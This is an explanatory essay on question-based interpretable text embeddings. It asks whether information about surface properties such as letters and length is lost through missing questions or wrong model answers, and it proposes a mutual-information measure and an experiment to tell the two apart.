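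| Reasoning per answer | Added cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.24 million |
| 50 tokens | $1.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 500 tokens | $13.2 million | $13.4 million |
| 3,306 tokens | $87.3 million | $87.5 million |

Fifty tokens is probably about enough to spell a ten-letter word and keep a running count, but going through a whole paragraph would take hundreds. The last row uses the average length of a Qwen model's output when Zhang, Tong and colleagues told it to delete a word from a sentence.

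These totals assume that every question needs reasoning, but most questions about topic don't. If only 50 of the 10,000 questions were about surface properties, using 500 tokens of reasoning for each answer to those 50 would add $66,000. A program could answer the questions about letters and length at almost no cost.

Reasoning is also affordable if GPT-4o-mini uses it only for the training answers, of which there are about 10 million. At 500 tokens each, it would cost $1,500. The training answers would be more accurate, but the classifiers would still have to find the letters in an opaque embedding.

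### The hierarchical version

Oda and colleagues extended CQG-MBQA in November 2026 by repeatedly splitting clusters of texts. They started with 40 clusters, split each into five, and kept splitting until they had 4,996 at the fourth level. Narrower clusters produce more specific questions. The second level has 861 questions and the fourth has 13,914.

They used the same prompt for writing questions and the same 0.8 threshold for duplicates, but they stopped selecting the best four questions per cluster because this might remove promising ones. They now use the quality score only to help decide which of two near-duplicates to keep. A letter question with a score of zero could therefore survive, as long as no similar question scored higher. The main obstacle is that GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to write one, because the prompt instructs it to separate clusters of similar meaning.

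GPT-4o-mini answers each question for 100 texts, compared with 1,000 in the original method, so the classifiers have less to learn from. Each classifier reduces the 1,024 numbers of the opaque embedding to eight and then to one, which takes about 8,200 adjustable parameters. A hundred examples may be enough to learn a topic that the embedding already separates clearly, but they are much less likely to be enough for a letter count, which the embedding may record only faintly.

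The threshold for a yes, τ, is another source of error. Oda and colleagues got the best results on their tests with τ at about 0.3, so the embedding can record a yes when the classifier considers a no more likely. They warn that a person may disagree with the yes answers if the threshold is too low. The best setting for comparing texts may therefore not give the most correct answers.

The hierarchy makes embeddings easier to read by replacing specific questions with more general ones from the level above. A separate model picks the general question that each specific question most strongly implies. The match isn't always good. In one published example, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", although a history lesson would fit only the first. The method picks the best available match even when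 none is close, so a question about length could appear to the reader as a question about a topic, though the embedding would still contain the answer to the original question.

### Medical questions and ratings of meaning

Some systems exclude surface questions on purpose. In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 8,855 questions to build an embedding for medical texts. They prompted the model to focus on "biomedical meaning", such as diseases, drugs and genes, and to avoid questions about the article itself, such as whether it discusses methods. They consider surface and stylistic distinctions inadequate for interpreting medical texts.

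One variant of QIME assigns yes or no by similarity instead of answering its questions. It turns the text and every question into opaque embeddings, then records a yes for the 256 questions most similar to the text and a no for the rest. A yes means that the question is about something related to the text, even if the correct answer is no.

In an example from Tang and colleagues, the text describes a lung cancer patient with chest pain whose scan showed no blocked coronary artery but did show that the cancer had spread. One of the three top-ranked questions is about evidence of a bacterial infection in the heart. The text mentions no infection, but both the text and the question are about chest and heart disease.

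This variant did better on average than QIME's classifiers at grouping, comparing and retrieving texts. An embedding evidently scores well on those tests if it records what a text is about, even if the answers are not literally true. The method would make little sense for surface questions. A text about word limits would be the most likely to get a yes to "Does the text have more than 10 words?", however short it was.

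*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) went further towards pure meaning. It describes each word in a text by 65 properties from neuroscience, such as colour, movement and pleasantness. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters rate how strongly each property applies from 0 to 6, giving a single number and no reasoning, and the method averages their ratings. The ratings concern what a word refers to, so "knife" can be more or less unpleasant depending on the sentence, but no property records that the word has five letters or a silent k.

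Kolling and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's, a comparison that the 96% figure for CQG-MBQA doesn't include. For 535 words without context, the models' averaged ratings correlated at 0.77 with published human ratings. For words in context, the team collected nearly 12,000 ratings from 921 people and found correlations of 0.64 and 0.69, which are 75% and 81% of the highest value possible given how much the people disagreed with each other. So direct answers from fairly small models can be good when the questions are about meaning.

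### An embedding that does ask about form

Question-based embeddings can include questions about surface properties. In *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) built LISA, an embedding meant to describe how people write, regardless of topic. LISA uses 768 statements, such as "The author is repeating words", instead of questions, and gives each a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true.

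GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, produced the statements by describing the style of 10,000 Reddit posts. Six of the prompts covered general aspects of style, such as grammar and punctuation, and another 87 targeted particular features from research on writing style, such as repeated words and swear words. The prompts told GPT-3 not to mention the topic, roughly the opposite of what the prompts for QIME did. A small model then learned to predict GPT-3's descriptions, and a second one learned to produce all 768 scores at once.

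LISA can give high scores to false statements about a text's form. For one post, "13 POT MORDE BABY WOOOOOOOOOOOO", it correctly gives a score of 1.00 to the statement that the author is using an elongated word. It also gives 1.00 to the statements that the author is using a single word and that the author uses two exclamation marks, although the post has five words and no exclamation marks.

Patel and colleagues also compared the first small model's scores with human judgments. These are some of the correlations:

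| What the score measures | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Informal language | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Incorrect grammar | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Simple language | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The model was much better at judging sentiment than at judging grammar or simplicity. None of these comparisons tests letters or length, and the models are old and small, so the numbers don't show how a current model would do. In the exclamation mark example, the embedding gave a statement about punctuation the wrong score, but it is unclear which model caused the mistake. GPT-3 may have described similar posts wrongly, or the small models may have learned badly from correct descriptions.

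## When surface content is missing, how can one tell a missing question from a wrong answer?

LISA's false statement about exclamation marks is an easy error to spot, because the statement is in the embedding and anyone can check it against the post. More often, people notice only that a question-based embedding does badly on a task that depends on surface content, and they have to work out whether the list lacked the right question or the model answered it incorrectly. There are examples in document search, brain recordings and research on the internals of language models, and in each the obvious explanation is incomplete.

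### Searching for documents

Benara and colleagues tried QA-Emb on a small search task with 4,000 queries and 5,210 documents from MS MARCO. GPT-4 wrote 2,000 yes/no questions based on what it knew about search queries, such as whether a query relates to a specific timeframe. Llama 3 answered every question for each query and document. Benara and colleagues then used a quarter of the queries to learn a weight for each question, because some answers help more than others to match a query to its document.

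They compared QA-Emb with methods that match words. The best of these was BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The main measure was mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the scores are averaged over all queries.

| Method | Numbers per text | Mean reciprocal rank | Right documents found at rank 1 |
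|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 27,677 | 0.37 | 28% |
| QA-Emb | 2,000 | 0.45 | 34% |
| BM25 | 27,677 | 0.77 | 69% |
| BM25 and QA-Emb together | 29,677 | 0.80 | 71% |

Missing questions seem the natural explanation for QA-Emb's low score. If a query contains an unusual name, the right document probably contains it too, and BM25 detects the match. To record the same information, QA-Emb would need a question for every word in the vocabulary, which is nearly 14 times as many questions as it had. Answering the existing questions more accurately wouldn't supply that information.

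But the bag of words contains the same 27,677 words as BM25 and did worse than QA-Emb. Much of BM25's lead must therefore come from how it weights the words, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.77 doesn't measure how much surface content QA-Emb lost. Llama 3's mistakes may also have contributed to the gap, since Benara and colleagues tested its accuracy on other questions, not these 2,000.

One could find out by adding questions of the form "Does the text contain this word?", answering them with a program, and learning the weights as before. If the score rose to near BM25's, the missing questions would account for most of the gap. Having Llama 3 answer the same questions would then show how much its errors lower the score.

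A designer might also leave such questions out on purpose. Sun and colleagues give the example of "Most people in the world like Apple" and the same sentence with "do not like" in place of "like". These sentences share almost all their words but have opposite meanings, so an embedding that mainly recorded words would place them too close together.

### Predicting brain activity

In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) built on QA-Emb to predict how people's brains respond to spoken stories. They started with 606 yes/no questions and kept the 35 that were most useful for predicting fMRI scans. These scans track the oxygen level of the blood, which changes over several seconds. The answers to the 35 questions predicted new scans 12% better on average than a Llama model's opaque representations, although the Llama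 representations were clearly better for one of the three main participants.

Singh and colleagues then used the same questions on recordings from 1,268 electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. Electrodes register changes much faster than fMRI, so the models answered each question for the current word, the last 1.5 seconds and the last 3 seconds, which gave 105 answers at each point. The researchers also added spectral features, which describe the sound itself. The combined model did about as well as the opaque representations of GPT-2 XL at many time points.

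The questions did much worse without the sound features. According to a review published in *Open reviews* (2026), the 35 questions alone were among the weakest models of the electrode data. The review quotes an explanation from Singh and colleagues, who expect more accurate "auditory QA" to improve the results because electrode recordings tend to reflect the sounds of speech more than fMRI does.

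Questions about sound may have been missing, although this explanation seems to be about wrong answers. Most of the 35 questions are about subjects such as touch, places, numbers, plans and beliefs, and it isn't clear that any were about sound. The models also worked from a transcript, which doesn't record a speaker's pitch or loudness, so no question about it could recover these, however accurate the model. Recovering them would take a model that can process audio, which Singh and colleagues suggest as a next step.

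The reviewer objects that sound can't explain the result. Llama and GPT-2 XL also received only text, yet their representations predicted the electrode data better than the sound features did, and adding the sound features to Llama's representations helped only a little. The reviewer suspects that fMRI misses some of what the electrodes pick up. If so, the 35 questions may have lacked the same content in both experiments, but the fMRI scans were too coarse to show that it was missing.

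The objection seems right about pitch and loudness, because anything that Llama's representations contain and the 35 answers lack must come from the text. Some of what is missing could still be surface content, because a transcript shows how long each word is and, with a dictionary and a corpus, how many syllables it has and how common it is. Singh and colleagues chose their questions by how well the answers predicted slow fMRI signals. This would favour topics that last for several seconds over properties that change with every word, so the selection may have removed useful surface questions.

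Adding word length, syllable counts and word frequency to the 35 answers would test this. There is some reason to expect an improvement. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Explain and Enhance the Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) found that a model built from interpretable features predicted the same electrode recordings better than any of the opaque speech models it tested, and that combining both kinds worked best.

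### Why a task score can hide wrong answers

Predicting brain activity is also a poor way to detect wrong answers. When Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa to imitate Llama 3, the two gave the same answer 88.5% of the time. If yes and no were equally common and the errors were symmetric, each of RoBERTa's answers would keep about half the information in Llama 3's. Yet the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction draws on many answers, so individual errors have little effect on it.

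Benara and colleagues also varied the number of questions and the answering model in the same experiment, which is the right kind of design for separating the two explanations. These are the average correlations:

| Who answers | 376 questions | 518 questions | 674 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| Llama 3 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3 with worked examples | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
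| Average of all three | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.116 |

Going from 376 to 674 questions made almost no difference with Mistral-7B and little with the others. Changing the answering model mattered slightly more at 674 questions than at 376. But all twelve correlations lie between 0.104 and 0.116, so this measure would probably fail to detect the complete loss of a surface property. Testing for a surface property directly is a better way to find out whether an embedding contains it.

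### A feature for tokens ending in "em"

The same problem arises when researchers use one language model to describe what happens inside another. They often break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to certain tokens. A language model then describes what those tokens have in common and answers yes/no questions about whether the description fits further examples.

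Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini received five examples of each feature and wrote a short description. The same model then judged whether the description fitted other examples, and the feature's score was the share of yes answers. One feature, described as "body part nouns", scored 1.0.

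Another feature responded to tokens that end in "em". Four of its five published examples contain the word "trembled", and the fifth contains "lem me", a form of "let me". The model described the feature as "tokens related to trembling or shaking actions", and this description scored 0.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the score was low because language models struggle with characters, citing Fu and colleagues' work on counting letters. That would make the failure a wrong answer. But the question was missing at the judging stage, because nobody asked the judging model whether the tokens ended in "em". It had to say whether they were related to trembling, and if the remaining examples came from other words, "no" was the correct answer.

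The mistake happened earlier, when the model wrote the description, and has at least two possible causes. The model may have missed the shared ending, which would support Cho and colleagues' explanation. Or it may have described trembling because most of the examples were about trembling, as a person might. The prompt may also have contributed, since it prohibits "non-semantic or non-linguistic terms", although it lists "words ending in 'ing'" as an example of a good description.

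Cho and colleagues used the same model to write descriptions and to judge them, so switching to a stronger model doesn't show which step failed. In the layer that contains the "em" feature, about 35% of the 6,120 active features scored 0 with both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, though many of these features have nothing to do with spelling. A simple check for the "em" feature would be to give the judging model the description "tokens ending in 'em'" and compare its answers with a program's. If they agreed, only the description was missing.

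### How opaque embeddings record length without being asked

An opaque embedding can contain surface content that nobody meant to put there. Conneau and colleagues' probe recovered sentence length from a translation network's embeddings. Later work found that length can get into an embedding more simply than by the network learning to measure it.

Earlier researchers had been surprised that an untrained language model, whose parameters are still random, could predict brain activity at all. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) studied an untrained GPT-2 XL. They showed that, for one widely used set of fMRI scans, it added no predictive power beyond the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage.

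Length gets in when the numbers for all the tokens are added up to represent the sentence. One step in the first layer turns values that average zero into values that average slightly more than zero. If each token contributes μ on average, a sentence of n tokens has a total of about

n × μ

The total for 20 tokens is therefore about four times the total for 5, and a probe can read the length from it.

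Averaging over the tokens instead of adding them up would remove this effect, but length can survive averaging too. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found features in Google's Gemma 2 model that are active on the first token of a sentence. If such a feature has the value v there and 0 everywhere else, its average over n tokens is

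v / n

With v equal to 1, this is 0.1 for ten tokens and 0.05 for twenty.

One of these first-token features was among the two most widely useful for predicting activity in the brain's language areas. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the number of tokens mainly reflected whether a sentence contained rare words, which tokenizers split into more pieces. The feature remained useful even though Lepori and colleagues' model also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are.

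Lepori and colleagues' features predicted brain activity better than QA-Emb. Most of these features concern meaning, such as people, emotions and places, so the whole difference should not be attributed to surface content. But none of the 29 questions in QA-Emb's compact list is about whether a sentence contains rare words. If that omission hurt QA-Emb's predictions, the problem was the choice of questions, since the evidence on word frequency suggests that a model would have answered such a question fairly well.

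The 29 questions may capture some of this content indirectly. The fifth most important was whether the sentence includes technical or specialised terminology. Singh and colleagues asked 12 researchers to rate their 35 questions, and this one proved considerably more useful than the researchers expected. Singh and colleagues think this is because the question is too abstract to match any well-known theory of the brain. Another possibility is that the answers partly record word frequency, since technical terms tend to be rare.

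### Measuring the two losses

The examples are hard to interpret because each compares systems that differ in several ways. A cleaner approach is to choose one surface property and measure how much information about it each step loses.

Mutual information is the standard measure. Let S be the property, such as whether a text has more than ten words, and let A be a set of answers about the text. Without the answers, the uncertainty about S is

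H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

where the sum runs over the possible values of S. For a yes/no property that is true of half of all texts, this is 1 bit. The mutual information between S and A is the amount by which the answers reduce the uncertainty:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about S that remains once the answers are known. The mutual information ranges from 0, when the answers are unrelated to S, to H(S), when they determine S.

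The total loss then splits into two parts:

asking loss = I(S; text) − I(S; true answers)

answering loss = I(S; true answers) − I(S; model's answers)

The asking loss is the information that would be missing even if every answer were correct, so it measures how much is missing because no question asked for it. The answering loss is the additional loss caused by the model's errors. When the text fully determines S, as it does for letters and length, I(S; text) equals H(S). For a speaker's pitch, I(S; text) would be close to 0, because the transcript contains almost no information about pitch to lose.

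The table applies the formulas to a yes/no property that is true of half of all texts, assuming that the other questions in the list are unrelated to it and that the model's errors are symmetric.

| Situation | Bits in the true answers | Bits in the model's answers | Asking loss | Answering loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question about the property | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A question answered correctly 77% of the time | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.78 |
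| A question always answered wrongly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The seven models Uzan and Pinter tested averaged 77% at counting a letter, though the test required an exact count and a yes/no question may be easier. At 77% accuracy, adding the question recovers less than a quarter of the missing information.

In the last row no information is lost, because a probe can learn to reverse the answers, but a person reading the embedding would believe the wrong answers. Question-based embeddings are meant for people to read, so one should report plain accuracy along with the two losses.

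### Why the answering loss can be negative

The asking loss can't be negative, because the true answers depend only on the text and so can't contain more information about S than the text does. But the model's errors may depend on S, so the answering loss can be negative.

Suppose that half of all texts are long and half are about health, with no connection between the two. The true answers to "Is it about health?" then contain no information about length. Now suppose that the model answers correctly for short texts but always says no for long ones because it misses their topic. A yes then means that the text is short, and a no means that it is long with a probability of 2/3. The model's answers contain about 0.31 bits of information about length, so the answering loss is −0.31.

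In Benara and colleagues' accuracy test, models answering the question "Is the input about math research?" wrongly said yes to some texts from other fields. Those texts usually contained numbers and mathematical notation. If the notation caused the errors, these wrong answers also reflected something about the text's form that correct answers would have left out.

A successful probe therefore does not prove that a list contains a good surface question. The probe may be using a correlated question, such as the one about terminology, or a pattern in the model's errors. Such a pattern could disappear when someone replaces the answering model with a better one.

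### Estimating the losses with a probe

With thousands of questions, there are far too many possible combinations of answers to calculate the mutual information directly. A probe can provide an estimate. One trains it to predict S from the answers and then tests it on new texts. If L is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct value of S, then apart from sampling error

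I(S; A) ≥ H(S) − L

A weak probe will underestimate the information, so the probes for the true answers and the model's answers should be of the same kind and have the same amount of training data. Even then, the difference between two underestimates only approximates the loss.

A more basic limitation is that the formulas only measure what went missing from an existing list, so they can't show whether adding a question would have helped. If a list has no question about letters, nearly all of the loss will count as asking loss, even if the answering model would have got every letter question wrong.

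### How many questions would it take?

If the missing questions are to blame, it matters how many are missing. Recording how often each letter occurs in a word, from 0 to 9 times, takes nine yes-or-no questions per letter ("Does it contain at least one r?", "At least two?" and so on), or 234 for all 26 letters. These questions would give the same answers for "listen" and "silent" because they ignore the order of the letters. Questions about position, such as "Is the third letter an s?", would tell the two apart.

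| What to record | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counts from 0 to 9 | 26 letters × 9 thresholds | 234 |
| The exact spelling of a word of up to 10 letters | 26 letters × 10 positions | 260 |
| The exact spelling of a text of up to 1,000 letters | 26 letters × 1,000 positions | 26,000 |
| Which words a text contains, from the vocabulary in the search test | One question per word | 27,677 |

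The 234 questions about letter counts would add only about 2% to the 9,614 questions in CQG-MBQA, so their number is no obstacle. But recording every word or the exact spelling of a whole text would take more questions than the rest of the embedding, and the result would be little more than a copy of the text.

### The best case for each explanation

The argument for missing questions is that the answering models have rarely been asked about surface content. None of the questions in QA-Emb's compact list is about letters or length, and CQG-MBQA's method of writing questions makes letter questions very unlikely. In the "em" example, the correct description never reached the judging model. Many surface questions are also much easier than exact counting. For example, checking whether a word contains a letter only requires recognising the letter, and several open models from 2026 are nearly perfect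 at that. On this view, a few hundred well-chosen questions would restore most of the lost content.

Those who blame wrong answers can reply that the questions are missing because models answer them badly. Benara and colleagues advise designers to choose questions that the model answers accurately, which rules out many questions about form. LISA does include statements about form, and some of its confident scores are clearly false. The systems in use also tend to get answers in the least reliable ways, either directly from small models or from classifiers that never receive the letters.

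Errors do even more damage when yes is rarely the correct answer, as it is for most of the 234 letter questions. Suppose that 5% of texts contain at least four k's and that the model is right 90% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Out of 1,000 texts, it will answer yes correctly for 45 and wrongly for 95, so only about a third of its yes answers are right. Its answers preserve about 0.12 of the 0.29 bits of information in this property. A program that always answered no would be right 95% of the time but give no information about the text, so high average accuracy on such questions is very weak evidence that the answers are informative.

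Adding the surface questions to an existing list would help show whether missing questions or wrong answers are the main problem. If it is missing questions, a probe should recover most of the surface content from the model's answers. If it is wrong answers, the probe should recover that content only when something more reliable than the model answers those questions.

### An experiment that separates them

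The way to find out is to write the surface questions by hand and have them answered in several ways. One would start with a large set of texts in which the surface property is unrelated to the topic, so that the existing questions can't give it away. The next step is to train the same kind of probe on each of these versions of the embedding:

1. The existing list of questions, with nothing added.
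2. The list plus the surface questions, answered by a program.
3. The same questions, answered directly by a language model.
4. The same questions, answered by that model with written-out reasoning.
5. The same questions, answered by classifiers that read an opaque embedding.

The table shows possible results for a yes/no property that is true of half the texts. The accuracies are made up, and the bits are calculated from them, assuming symmetric errors.

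| Who answers the surface question | Accuracy | Bits kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (existing list only) | n/a | 0 |
| A program | 100% | 1 |
| A model, directly | 77% | 0.22 |
| A model, with reasoning | 95% | 0.71 |
| A classifier | 60% | 0.03 |

In this case the existing list has an asking loss of 1 bit. Adding the question and relying on direct answers would recover only 0.22 bits, and reasoning would recover another 0.49 bits. If direct answers were 97% accurate, they would recover 0.81 bits, and the missing question would have been most of the problem.

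When a property exactly matches a question, the program is guaranteed to score 1 bit, so its score serves only as a ceiling. The score is more informative when the questions cover a property only partly. For example, the program's answers to five threshold questions about length would show how much information about the exact length is lost between the thresholds.

The classifiers can fail for different reasons, so one set should learn from the program's answers and another from the language model's direct answers. If both sets did badly, the opaque embedding would probably lack the information or hold it in a form that the classifiers can't extract. If only the second set did badly, the cause would be the model's errors in the training answers.

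The experiment also needs a control for the number of questions, since a probe may do slightly better or worse just because it has 234 more answers. Shuffling the added answers among the texts would keep their number the same while removing their connection to each text.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Benara and colleagues varied both the questions and the answering model, but they measured brain prediction, which barely changed with either. Singh and colleagues added sound features computed from the audio, which is close to having a program answer, but they didn't compare this with a model's answers to questions about sound. Zhang, Tong and colleagues compared direct answers with reasoning on letter tasks, though not as part of an embedding. None of these studies asks a program, a model and a classifier the same surface questions and then tests what the embedding retains.

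Cost is not an obstacle. At the rate Sun and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o-mini, direct answers to 234 questions about 10,000 short texts would cost about $7. Including 500 tokens of reasoning in every answer would add less than $1,000.
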